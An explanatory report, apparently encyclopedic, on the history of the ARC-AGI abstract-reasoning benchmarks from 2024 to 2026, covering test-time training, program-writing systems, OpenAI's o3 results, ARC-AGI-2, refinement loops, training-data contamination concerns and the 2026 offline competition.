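One experiment that uses no words replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with punctuation marks, which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, so about a sixth of its score depended on the notation. The model may have been using the order of the digits, training on ARC tasks may have fitted it to the standard format, or rows of punctuation may simply be harder for it to process.

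Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 ConceptARC concepts and recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples. They then tested whether the activity for one puzzle was closer to the activity for a related puzzle than to that for an unrelated one. In the middle layers, it was closer 73% of the time when the related puzzle shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% of the time when it shared a concept, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result for operations hardly changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

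So the model represents something that different puzzles share, but it is closer to "what to do" than to ideas such as "inside and outside". The results don't show that the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect, which is logically fair because a few examples always leave some ambiguity. A problem from Webb and colleagues shows how reasonable an unintended rule can be. It uses a shuffled alphabet, and "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of that alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same answer here. The two rules give different answers for "h r q a j", which becomes "j r q a h" when sorted and "h a q r j" when swapped.

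People also choose unintended rules that fit the examples. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample of wrong answers to letter-string problems, 39% of people's answers followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed the rules behind people's wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1 and concluded that they were often simpler than the intended rule. Some of the models' unintended rules were more complicated than the intended one. For a puzzle that asked for one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure for deleting the background and finding the shortest period of each row.

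The models were less likely to solve a new case when they gave an unintended rule. The percentages from Beger and colleagues imply that o3 gave about 137 unintended rules on the text puzzles, and that about 76 of them, or 55%, came with a correct grid. Its intended rules came with a correct grid 96% of the time, and Gemini's figures were almost the same. Part of this gap is expected, because the designers' rule determines which grid counts as correct. The models may also have given unintended rules more often on the harder puzzles. Still, a rule that fits the examples but fails on new cases almost half the time is a poor basis for predicting what the puzzle-maker wants.

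Some unintended rules are worse than others. One of Claude's rules identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle, but not on a new stack with a solid shape at the bottom. A rule about colour digits is worse, because renumbering the colours can change its answer even though the picture stays the same. In scientific work, though, a researcher may want a pattern that no human would think of, provided it holds on new data.

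### Tests of newer models

A model that has found a rule should be able to apply it more than once. ConceptARC has three test grids for each puzzle, while Mondorf and colleagues made ten for each of their puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

If the model either found a puzzle's rule or missed it entirely, it would solve all ten grids or none. If it made errors at random at its average rate, it would solve all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result falls between these two cases, which suggests that the model finds some rules fully and others only in part, or that it often makes mistakes in applying them. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the tested models solved all ten grids, so unsolvable puzzles can't explain most of the failures.

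Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each task in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five input-output pairs follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
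- work back from an output to a possible input

Under ordinary scoring, the models solved between 63% and 89% of the tasks, but they passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. The models' ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini passed all five tests more often, by 21 percentage points. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%.

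Some of that drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 47% of the time. To measure how much the variety of the tests mattered, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests again, and in 20.2% when given one test five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures on these tasks.

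Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradicted rules they had written correctly as programs. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed in 21% of cases. Low agreement is expected here, because an answer that breaks the true rule will nearly always conflict with a program that follows it. Each test also began in a new session, so the model had to find the rule again. The result is better evidence that models find or apply a rule unreliably than that they hold a rule and ignore it.

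Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the five tests. No one appears to have done a similar study yet of GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, or to have classified the rules stated by any model newer than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as intended or unintended.

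## Learning at test time and the o3 result, 2024

For several years, the best ARC-AGI-1 programs searched through operations that developers had written in advance. In 2024 they fell behind systems built on language models, which relied heavily on computation at test time. Some retrained the model on the task's examples, and others had it write thousands of candidate programs. OpenAI's o3 reasoned at great length before answering.

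ARC Prize's *Results* lists the leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of late 2026 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scores 87.5%, the same as o3's best result in 2024.

### The rules of ARC Prize 2024

The contest opened on Kaggle in June 2024 and offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the 100 fully private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Each entry had 12 hours on a machine with one or two modest graphics processors, about $10 worth of computing. Entries had no internet access, so they couldn't use commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Teams got two attempts at each test input and had to publish their code to win a prize.

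No team reached 85%. Over five months, 1,430 teams made 17,789 submissions, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved both of those scores but won no prize because it kept its code secret. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. Hand-written search had also improved, and Agnis Liukis used it to take third place with 40%, about twice the winning score of 2020.

ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for commercial models, using the semi-private tasks and allowing up to $10,000 per entry. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 5%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview 18%. Jeremy Berman led with 53.6%, using programs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and improved over several generations. His *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the method.

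The top scores on the two leaderboards were close, although one allowed about 1,000 times as much computing power. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that better methods could matter more than computing power. The comparison is loose because the leaderboards used different tasks and different kinds of model.

### Training on the task itself

Test-time training changes a language model's weights for a new task, using the few example pairs that come with it. MindsAI brought the method to ARC in 2023. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani et al., 2024) made a version available for anyone to study.

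The invented task with the red and blue objects, in which red slides right until it touches blue, shows how it works:

1. **Leave one pair out.** The model gets the first pair as an example and must predict the output of the second, which the program already knows. Swapping the pairs gives another exercise.
2. **Transform the grids.** If the program turns every grid clockwise, red falls until it lands on blue. If it swaps the colours, green slides until it touches yellow. In this way a few pairs become as many as 250 exercises.
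3. **Fine-tune.** The model trains briefly on these exercises. Most of its weights stay fixed, and only a small added set changes. Each task gets its own set.
4. **Predict.** The model solves several transformed versions of the real test, and the program turns the answers back to the original orientation and colours.
5. **Vote.** The three most common answers from each kind of transformation go forward, and the two most common overall become the two attempts.

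In an experiment on 80 public evaluation tasks, test-time training raised a small model's score about sixfold. Without the transformations, the model solved 16 fewer tasks, a 55% drop. Training on single pairs instead of leave-one-out exercises reduced the number solved by 11.

Learning at test time raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public ARC evaluation tasks. The model didn't start near zero because it had already trained on synthetic puzzles in the ARC format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, the method also raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, although it lowered the score on evaluating Boolean expressions.

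The extra exercises contain less new information than their number suggests. In the invented task, red starts two cells from blue in both examples, and rotating or recolouring the grids doesn't change that distance. "Move two cells" and "move until it touches" therefore fit all the exercises equally well, and the model's choice between them has to come from its earlier training. The developers also supplied the knowledge that ARC rules usually still hold when the grids are rotated or recoloured.

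*The LLM ARChitect*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, describes the system that won the contest. The team replaced the model's vocabulary of over 120,000 tokens with one of 64, so that each cell was a single token. Before the contest run, they trained the model on several hundred thousand examples, including variations of all 400 public evaluation tasks. On Kaggle, the model then spent more than five of its 12 hours training on the example pairs of the hidden tasks, in two large batches instead of one task at a time.

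The ARChitects also changed how the model produced its answers. A language model writes a grid cell by cell, with a probability for each possible next cell. Always taking the most probable cell can produce a wrong grid, because one mistake affects every cell after it. Their program instead followed every possible sequence of cells until its total probability fell below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, at most ten complete grids can remain for each version of the task.

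To choose among the remaining candidates, the program multiplied each grid's probabilities across eight orientations of the task and chose the grid with the highest product. With just two orientations, for example, a grid with probabilities of 50% and 1% would score 0.5% and lose to a grid with 20% in both, which would score 4%. On 100 public tasks held back from training, the candidates included the right grid about 80 times. The program picked it for 60.5 tasks without the extra orientations and for 72.5 with them (a task with two test inputs can count as half solved).

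Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% with fixed weights, and another fixed-weight model scored 18% on the private tasks. These published results contradict Chollet and colleagues' statement that no system predicting grids with fixed weights scored above 11%. Both scores are far below the ARChitects' 53.5%, and later teams kept using test-time training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the next year's winner built on the ARChitects' system.

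### Predicting the grid or writing a program

The ARChitects' model predicted the output grid directly. A model can also write a program that turns inputs into outputs, and run it on the test input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, calling the first transduction and the second induction.

The researchers trained both methods from the same language model on the same puzzles, which made the comparison unusually fair. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each able to solve one ARC training task and generate new inputs for it. GPT-4 and a smaller model then mixed and altered these programs to create 100,000 new puzzles. After training, the program-writing model produced 2,048 programs per task, and the researchers kept those that reproduced all the examples.

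The program-writing model solved 18.8% of the public evaluation tasks, and the grid-predicting model solved 15.3%. Each missed most of the tasks the other solved. When the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, each method kept solving much the same tasks, so the difference was not due to the starting points.

Programs did better on counting, exact calculation and tasks that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better on judgements that are hard to define in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A program can count 17 cells without error, but a programmer would struggle to write a definition of "roughly vertical" that covers every untidy shape.

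Another advantage of a program is that the computer can check it against the examples, so Li and colleagues used a program whenever one fitted and the predicted grid otherwise. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer to the test, as "move red two cells" would in the invented task.

They then used up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles and 20,000 programs per task. All the scores below are for the public evaluation tasks, with two attempts:

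| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicting grids, fixed weights | 29.1% |
| Writing programs | 38.0% |
| Predicting grids, with test-time training and scoring from several orientations | 43.0% |
| Programs, with predicted grids as a fallback | 56.8% |
| Li and colleagues' models with Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training | 61.9% |
| Average person in H-ARC | 60.2% |

Li and colleagues' models beat people on the fifth of the tasks that people found hardest, but did worse than people on the easiest fifth. The combined system that scored 61.9% scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. The last two rows therefore don't show that machines had come to solve ARC as people do.

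The two methods may also be less different than they first seemed. Li and colleagues' grid predictor solved 42% of the tasks that the program writer solved. With improved test-time training, Akyürek and colleagues raised this share to 73.5%.

Training on 400,000 puzzles seems to defeat the purpose of a test of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the real training data were the 160 programs they had by then written by hand, and that the rest was computation. This reasonably describes how little human work the system needed. In Chollet's formula, however, what the systems learned from those puzzles still counts as priors, and it went far beyond core knowledge.

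### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes about six days of work using an ordinary commercial model without retraining it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave GPT-4o each task as images and as text, with worked examples of careful reasoning, and asked for a Python program. He collected about 5,000 programs per task.

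Next he showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising failed programs for each task and asked for corrections, which gave about 3,000 more programs. He then chose answers by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples. With three guesses per task, sampling alone solved 37% of a set of 100 public evaluation tasks, and the corrections raised this to 50%.

Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about three percentage points. He estimated that reaching 70% at that rate would take around two million programs per task. He attributed much of the difficulty to GPT-4o's poor vision, because the model couldn't reliably read the colours in grids larger than 12×12.

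In the official results, Greenblatt scored 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones. The similar scores make it unlikely that his result came from GPT-4o having seen the public tasks in training, which had been one worry. ARC Prize reports that this run used 2,048 programs per task.

Greenblatt used the result to dispute Chollet's claim that language models don't learn while answering. He argued that if solving half of the tasks takes some learning, and choosing among a few thousand programs isn't learning, then the model must have learned something from the examples in its prompt. Chollet replied that generating and checking programs is program synthesis, with the language model guiding the search, a combination he had recommended for years.

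A comparison with Wind's 2020 program supports Greenblatt's view of how much the model contributed. Wind's program stored up to 10 million candidates for a task, while GPT-4o solved a larger share of the public evaluation tasks with about 8,000. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o worked out new rules or recognised familiar ones, a long-standing uncertainty about learning from a prompt.

### OpenAI's o3-preview

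On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported its results. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview, because OpenAI released a different version. OpenAI had ARC Prize test it at two settings, one with six attempts per task and one with 1,024, and the most common answer was apparently the one scored.

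| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on the 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning.

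The costs are estimates because OpenAI didn't publish its costs. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, ARC Prize first estimated the larger setting at about $3,400 a task, then raised that to about $30,000 in 2025. The $4,560 in the table comes from a later revision based on the price of o3-pro, another OpenAI model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

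o3's score of 87.5% was above the 85% target but didn't qualify for the grand prize, because o3 ran on OpenAI's computers and its code was secret. Both of its scores on the public tasks were well above the average H-ARC participant's 60.2%, but below the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who tried the original hidden tasks.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training for comparison.

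### The o3 that OpenAI released

The public version of o3, released in April 2025, did much worse. It scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

At high effort, the model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because answers to easier tasks tended to come back first, so the 82% almost certainly overstated the model's accuracy on the full set.

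ARC Prize listed five differences between o3-preview and the released o3. The released version was a different model, and it had less computing power available for each question. It could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though the internet text in its training data probably included some. All of these changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 53%.

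### Adaptation, search or training

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet called the o3 result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. He argued that earlier language models could only retrieve and apply stored patterns, while o3 could combine what it knew into a new procedure for a new task. He also wrote that o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks and would probably do badly on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2.

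Melanie Mitchell was more doubtful in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She had valued ARC because solving it was supposed to require little or no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and not much computing. In her view, the contest winners had broken all three conditions. The o3 model had also trained on ARC tasks and used an enormous amount of computing.

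The scores on unpublished tasks support Chollet's claim that o3 could handle tasks it hadn't seen. With six attempts, o3 scored seven points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. ARC Prize treated a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, and the combined system of Akyürek, Li and their colleagues had a gap of 15 points. The semi-private tasks could in principle have leaked, because earlier OpenAI models had received them through the company's interface.

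Chollet had much less evidence for his account of how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which were promising, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought o3 might simply be one language model writing out its reasoning. Neither o3's score nor what OpenAI had published was enough to determine which explanation was right.

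Mitchell called the method "brute-force compute", then withdrew the phrase because a trained model was guiding the search. The published figures support the correction. Going from six attempts to 1,024 added only 12 points, and Greenblatt's 2,048 GPT-4o programs per task had reached 43%. The number of attempts therefore explains little of o3's lead, most of which must have come from what happened within each attempt, although an attempt of 56,000 tokens is long enough to try and reject many ideas.

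Her complaint about cost was fair in 2024, when even o3's cheaper setting cost about five times as much as a person. But the test turned out not to require that much spending. *Product of Experts with LLMs*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, later reported 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks for about two cents a task, although its system was built for ARC and o3 was a general-purpose model.

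The effect of training on the 300 public tasks is harder to assess. ARC Prize published those tasks for practice, and the contest entries had used them much more heavily. The released o3 scored 53% without direct ARC training, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, so most of the advance over earlier models doesn't depend on that training. The training could still account for some of the difference between the released model's 53% and the trained version's 75.7%, but ARC Prize couldn't measure how much.

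Chollet saw o3's failures on easy tasks as evidence of "fundamental differences with human intelligence", but some may have a more ordinary cause, the size of the grid. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar analysed the published answers and found that o3 beat the average person on small grids and did worse on large ones, while grid size made no difference to how hard people found a task. A model that reads and writes a grid as a long string of digits has more chances to make a mistake on a large one, even if it has found the rule.

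Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 could solve variations of the same tasks and use the same concepts elsewhere. Beger and colleagues later tested part of this on the released o3, using ConceptARC. When o3 produced a correct grid, it usually, but not always, gave the intended rule. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the test on o3-preview because the company never released it.

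## ARC-AGI-2, from near zero to saturation, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1. It has the same format, but its rules are harder to find, and the best systems scored about 3% that spring. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, though it was unclear how much of such a score came from training on similar puzzles.

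### What the new puzzles added

A typical ARC-AGI-1 task has one main rule, such as "objects fall down". Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 so that solvers would have to combine ideas, and they describe four ways in which its tasks do this:

- **Interacting rules:** in one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects, and puts each one into the hole that has its shape.
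- **Dependent steps:** each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't place the last object without placing all the others.
- **Rules that depend on context:** a cue in the grid determines how the rule applies.
- **Symbols defined within the task:** in one task, small coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

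The grids also tend to be larger and contain more objects. Reviewers compared the tasks by eye and removed overlaps where they thought one program could solve two tasks.

### A rule that depends on a cue

In one real task, the solver stacks shapes against one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side. The invented task below is a smaller version. R, B, G and Y are red, blue, green and yellow cells, and a dot is a black cell.

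```
Example 1
. . R Y R . . . .        R Y R . . . . . .
. . . B G B . . .   →    . . . . . . B G B

Example 2
. . . B Y B . . .        . . . . . . B Y B
. . . . R G R . .   →    R G R . . . . . .

Test
. R G R . . R Y R .
. . B G B . . . . .   →    ?
```

Every bar slides to one edge, and the solver has to work out what determines the edge. After the first example it could be the row (the upper bar goes left), the colour in the middle (yellow goes left) or the colour of the ends (red goes left). In the second example, the upper bar has a yellow middle and goes right, so only the colour of the ends still fits. In the test, both bars in the top row therefore go left, and the bar below them goes right:

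```
R G R R Y R . . . .
. . . . . . . B G B
```

Neither example has two bars in one row. The solver needs the core knowledge that solid objects don't pass through each other to see that the second bar stops against the first.

Blind search also needs more computation to find rules like this. The program that won the 2020 contest had 142 operations, so it could form 142 rules of the type "do X to everything". If its library also had 50 conditions, it could form about a million rules of the type "do X to the objects that meet this condition, and Y to the rest".

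### Tests on people

For the new test, ARC Prize brought 407 people into a conference room in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on a test grid.

Chollet and colleagues report that each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public. This is partly a result of selection, because they dropped any task that fewer than two people had solved. As in H-ARC, a task can count as solvable even if most people fail it.

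The average person therefore scores well below 100%. Chollet and colleagues report 75% averaged by task and 66% across all attempted test grids. Both figures may understate what people can do, because anyone who looked at a task for more than five seconds counted as having attempted it, even if they then skipped it.

The researchers also used these results to divide the tasks so that average human success on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by at most one percentage point.

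### The first machine scores

Chollet and colleagues published these scores in May 2025. Both columns are for semi-private tasks.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects (2024 contest winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Wind's program (2020 contest winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
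| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so 3% is three or four tasks. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, and the order of the systems in the right-hand column means very little.

"ARC-AGI-2: A New Challenge for Frontier AI Reasoning Systems" attributes the sharp drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to the need to combine rules, which it illustrates with example tasks but doesn't test in a controlled experiment. Larger grids may also have contributed, since o3 had already done worse on large grids in ARC-AGI-1. The first scores therefore don't show whether the models failed to find the rules or made mistakes in reading and writing the grids.

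### Refinement loops

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a task, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. On the invented task, a model might first write a program that slides every bar left, which fails on the blue bar in the first example. A second program, which bases each bar's movement on its row, passes the first example but fails the second. A third, which uses the colour of the ends, passes both.

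Greenblatt and Berman had used such loops in 2024. In his 2025 system, Berman had the model improve plain-language instructions instead of code. Another entrant, E. Pang, still used Python and saved useful pieces of earlier programs in a library for later tasks.

The company Poetiq built a system that runs commercial models in a loop. The model writes code for a task, the system runs and checks the code and fixes errors, and several independent runs contribute to the final answer, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task.

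SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, trains a language model on the records of its own searches, so that it is better at writing and correcting programs in the next search. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written library of operations or a set of human solutions to learn from.

*ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning models run a similar loop internally when they write out an idea, find a problem and try again. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. Longer reasoning leaves more room for checking, but this task evidently didn't require it.

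### Generated puzzles and the 2025 competition

The 2025 contest on Kaggle offered a grand prize of $700,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks. Each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each, using four modest graphics processors and no internet access. 1,455 teams entered, and none came close to 85%.

NVARC, a team made up of NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won with 24.03% at about $0.20 a task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. All three used test-time training or other ways of improving their answers during the test.

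According to NVIDIA, NVARC's main model has four billion weights, which is small for a language model. The team first trained it on many generated puzzles, then trained it further on the examples of the hidden tasks, as the ARChitects had done in 2024. They also added components from a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

Generating puzzles takes little work once somebody has written the first programs. For the invented task, a short program could place the bars at random and compute the correct output for each puzzle. A developer could then vary the rule. Excluding black, there are 72 ways to choose one colour that sends a bar one way and another that sends it the opposite way. The cue can be in the ends or the middle, and the bars can slide horizontally or vertically, which makes 288 rules. About 4,000 families of this size would give more than a million rules, each with as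 many grids as the developer wanted.

A model trained on so many puzzles still has to find the rule of a new one, but its training, like that of Li and colleagues' models, included many rules of the same general type. NVARC's 24% is therefore good evidence that a small model can solve some difficult hidden tasks cheaply after a lot of preparation, but weak evidence of how well it would learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

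### Small networks without general pretraining

Other entrants trained tiny networks from random starting weights instead of using language models. The networks' only sources of information were the puzzles and whatever the designers had built in.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was an early example. ARC Prize analyzed it in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025.

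The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, builds on HRM and uses a single network with seven million weights. It keeps a draft of the output grid and a set of internal notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the draft and the earlier notes, then uses the notes to revise the draft. After up to 16 rounds, the draft becomes the answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won the 2025 paper prize.

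CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses the least training data of these methods. It trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a home graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the known grids. In the invented task, "red ends go left, blue ends go right" is shorter than a list of where each bar ends up. A description that is short because it uses the rule should also produce the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

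These results show that a system can solve some ARC tasks without training on text, though such systems do not yet learn a rule from three examples as a person does. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the example pairs of the puzzles it is tested on. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsolved by systems that learn from so little data without language models or large sets of synthetic puzzles.

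### Signs that models had met ARC before

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize checked the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think and found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but ARC Prize does display 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its puzzles. If the ten colours were assigned to the digits at random, both would match about once in 90 tries.

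*ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data are well represented in the model. The quotation is strong evidence for that, but it doesn't show that Gemini had seen any hidden task. Gemini could have learned the colour code from public sources, because the public tasks have been online since 2019, along with programs for displaying them and many discussions of how to solve them.

ARC Prize worries about what it calls overfitting on knowledge, a broader problem than leaked answers. It argues that reasoning models can now adapt to tasks some distance from their training data, so a hidden set no longer protects a test if the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones. A company could train a model on the public tasks and on huge numbers of generated ones. The model would then do well on the hidden set without having memorised any of it, and its score would be weaker evidence of its ability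 to handle something new.

Companies had a commercial reason to do this, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all published ARC scores for their models in 2025. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the effect was deliberate or accidental, or how large it was. The experiment that replaced the digits with punctuation marks is partial evidence. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability to find the rules, but that ability could have come from practice on similar puzzles.

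### The leading models in 2026

When ARC Prize closed its 2025 contest, the best commercial model without an added loop was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. *ARC Prize 2025* judged that accuracy on the two grid tests was by then mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The results page of ARC Prize shows how quickly the accuracy problem went away:

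| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

All of these scores are well above the average of the people ARC Prize tested. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, missing about five of the 120 tasks. The three November models differ by only two or three tasks, so the test can no longer rank the leading models.

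ARC-AGI-2 still separates smaller and cheaper models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%. If practice on the grid format were enough, we might expect a smaller drop between the two tests. ARC-AGI-2 evidently requires something more, which could be skill with larger grids as well as with combined rules.

Refinement loops became less important as the models improved. By mid-2026, according to *Think Through a Bottleneck*, a loop from the company Imbue had reached 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $8.71 a task. The paper's own system scored 87.8% with the same model at $3.98 a task. That system runs the model repeatedly and submits the first grid that enough separate runs agree on. If there is no such agreement after 25 runs, it submits a grid that two runs produced. A few months later, GPT-6.2 on its own did about as well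 as Imbue's system.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* had predicted this for its own method, which combines answers from several kinds of search. The paper noted that a single model's score could nearly double from one release to the next, and said the advantage of any fixed combination over its best member would probably shrink.

### The offline competition of 2026

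The 2026 contest was the last on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept the target of 85% on the private tasks and offered $700,000 in total, with a grand prize for the top score whether or not anyone reached the target. Entries again ran without internet access.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The best private score a year earlier had been 24%. Chen won about $450,000 in score and paper prizes, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls his award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

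*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of a language model act as independent agents, each with its own workspace. Each agent writes a program for the puzzle's rule, runs it on the examples and corrects it. A refiner stage then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate grids. The method is closer to Poetiq's loop than to NVARC's test-time training. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks.

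The model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights anyone can download. It has 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as NVARC's, and much of the work was fitting it into memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight it would need about 350 gigabytes, but the four processors have 96 in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", which are sections of the network that handle only part of the input, and stored the others at three bits per weight. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. To speed up generation, a small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the large model only checks them. One of the submissions also used weights from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

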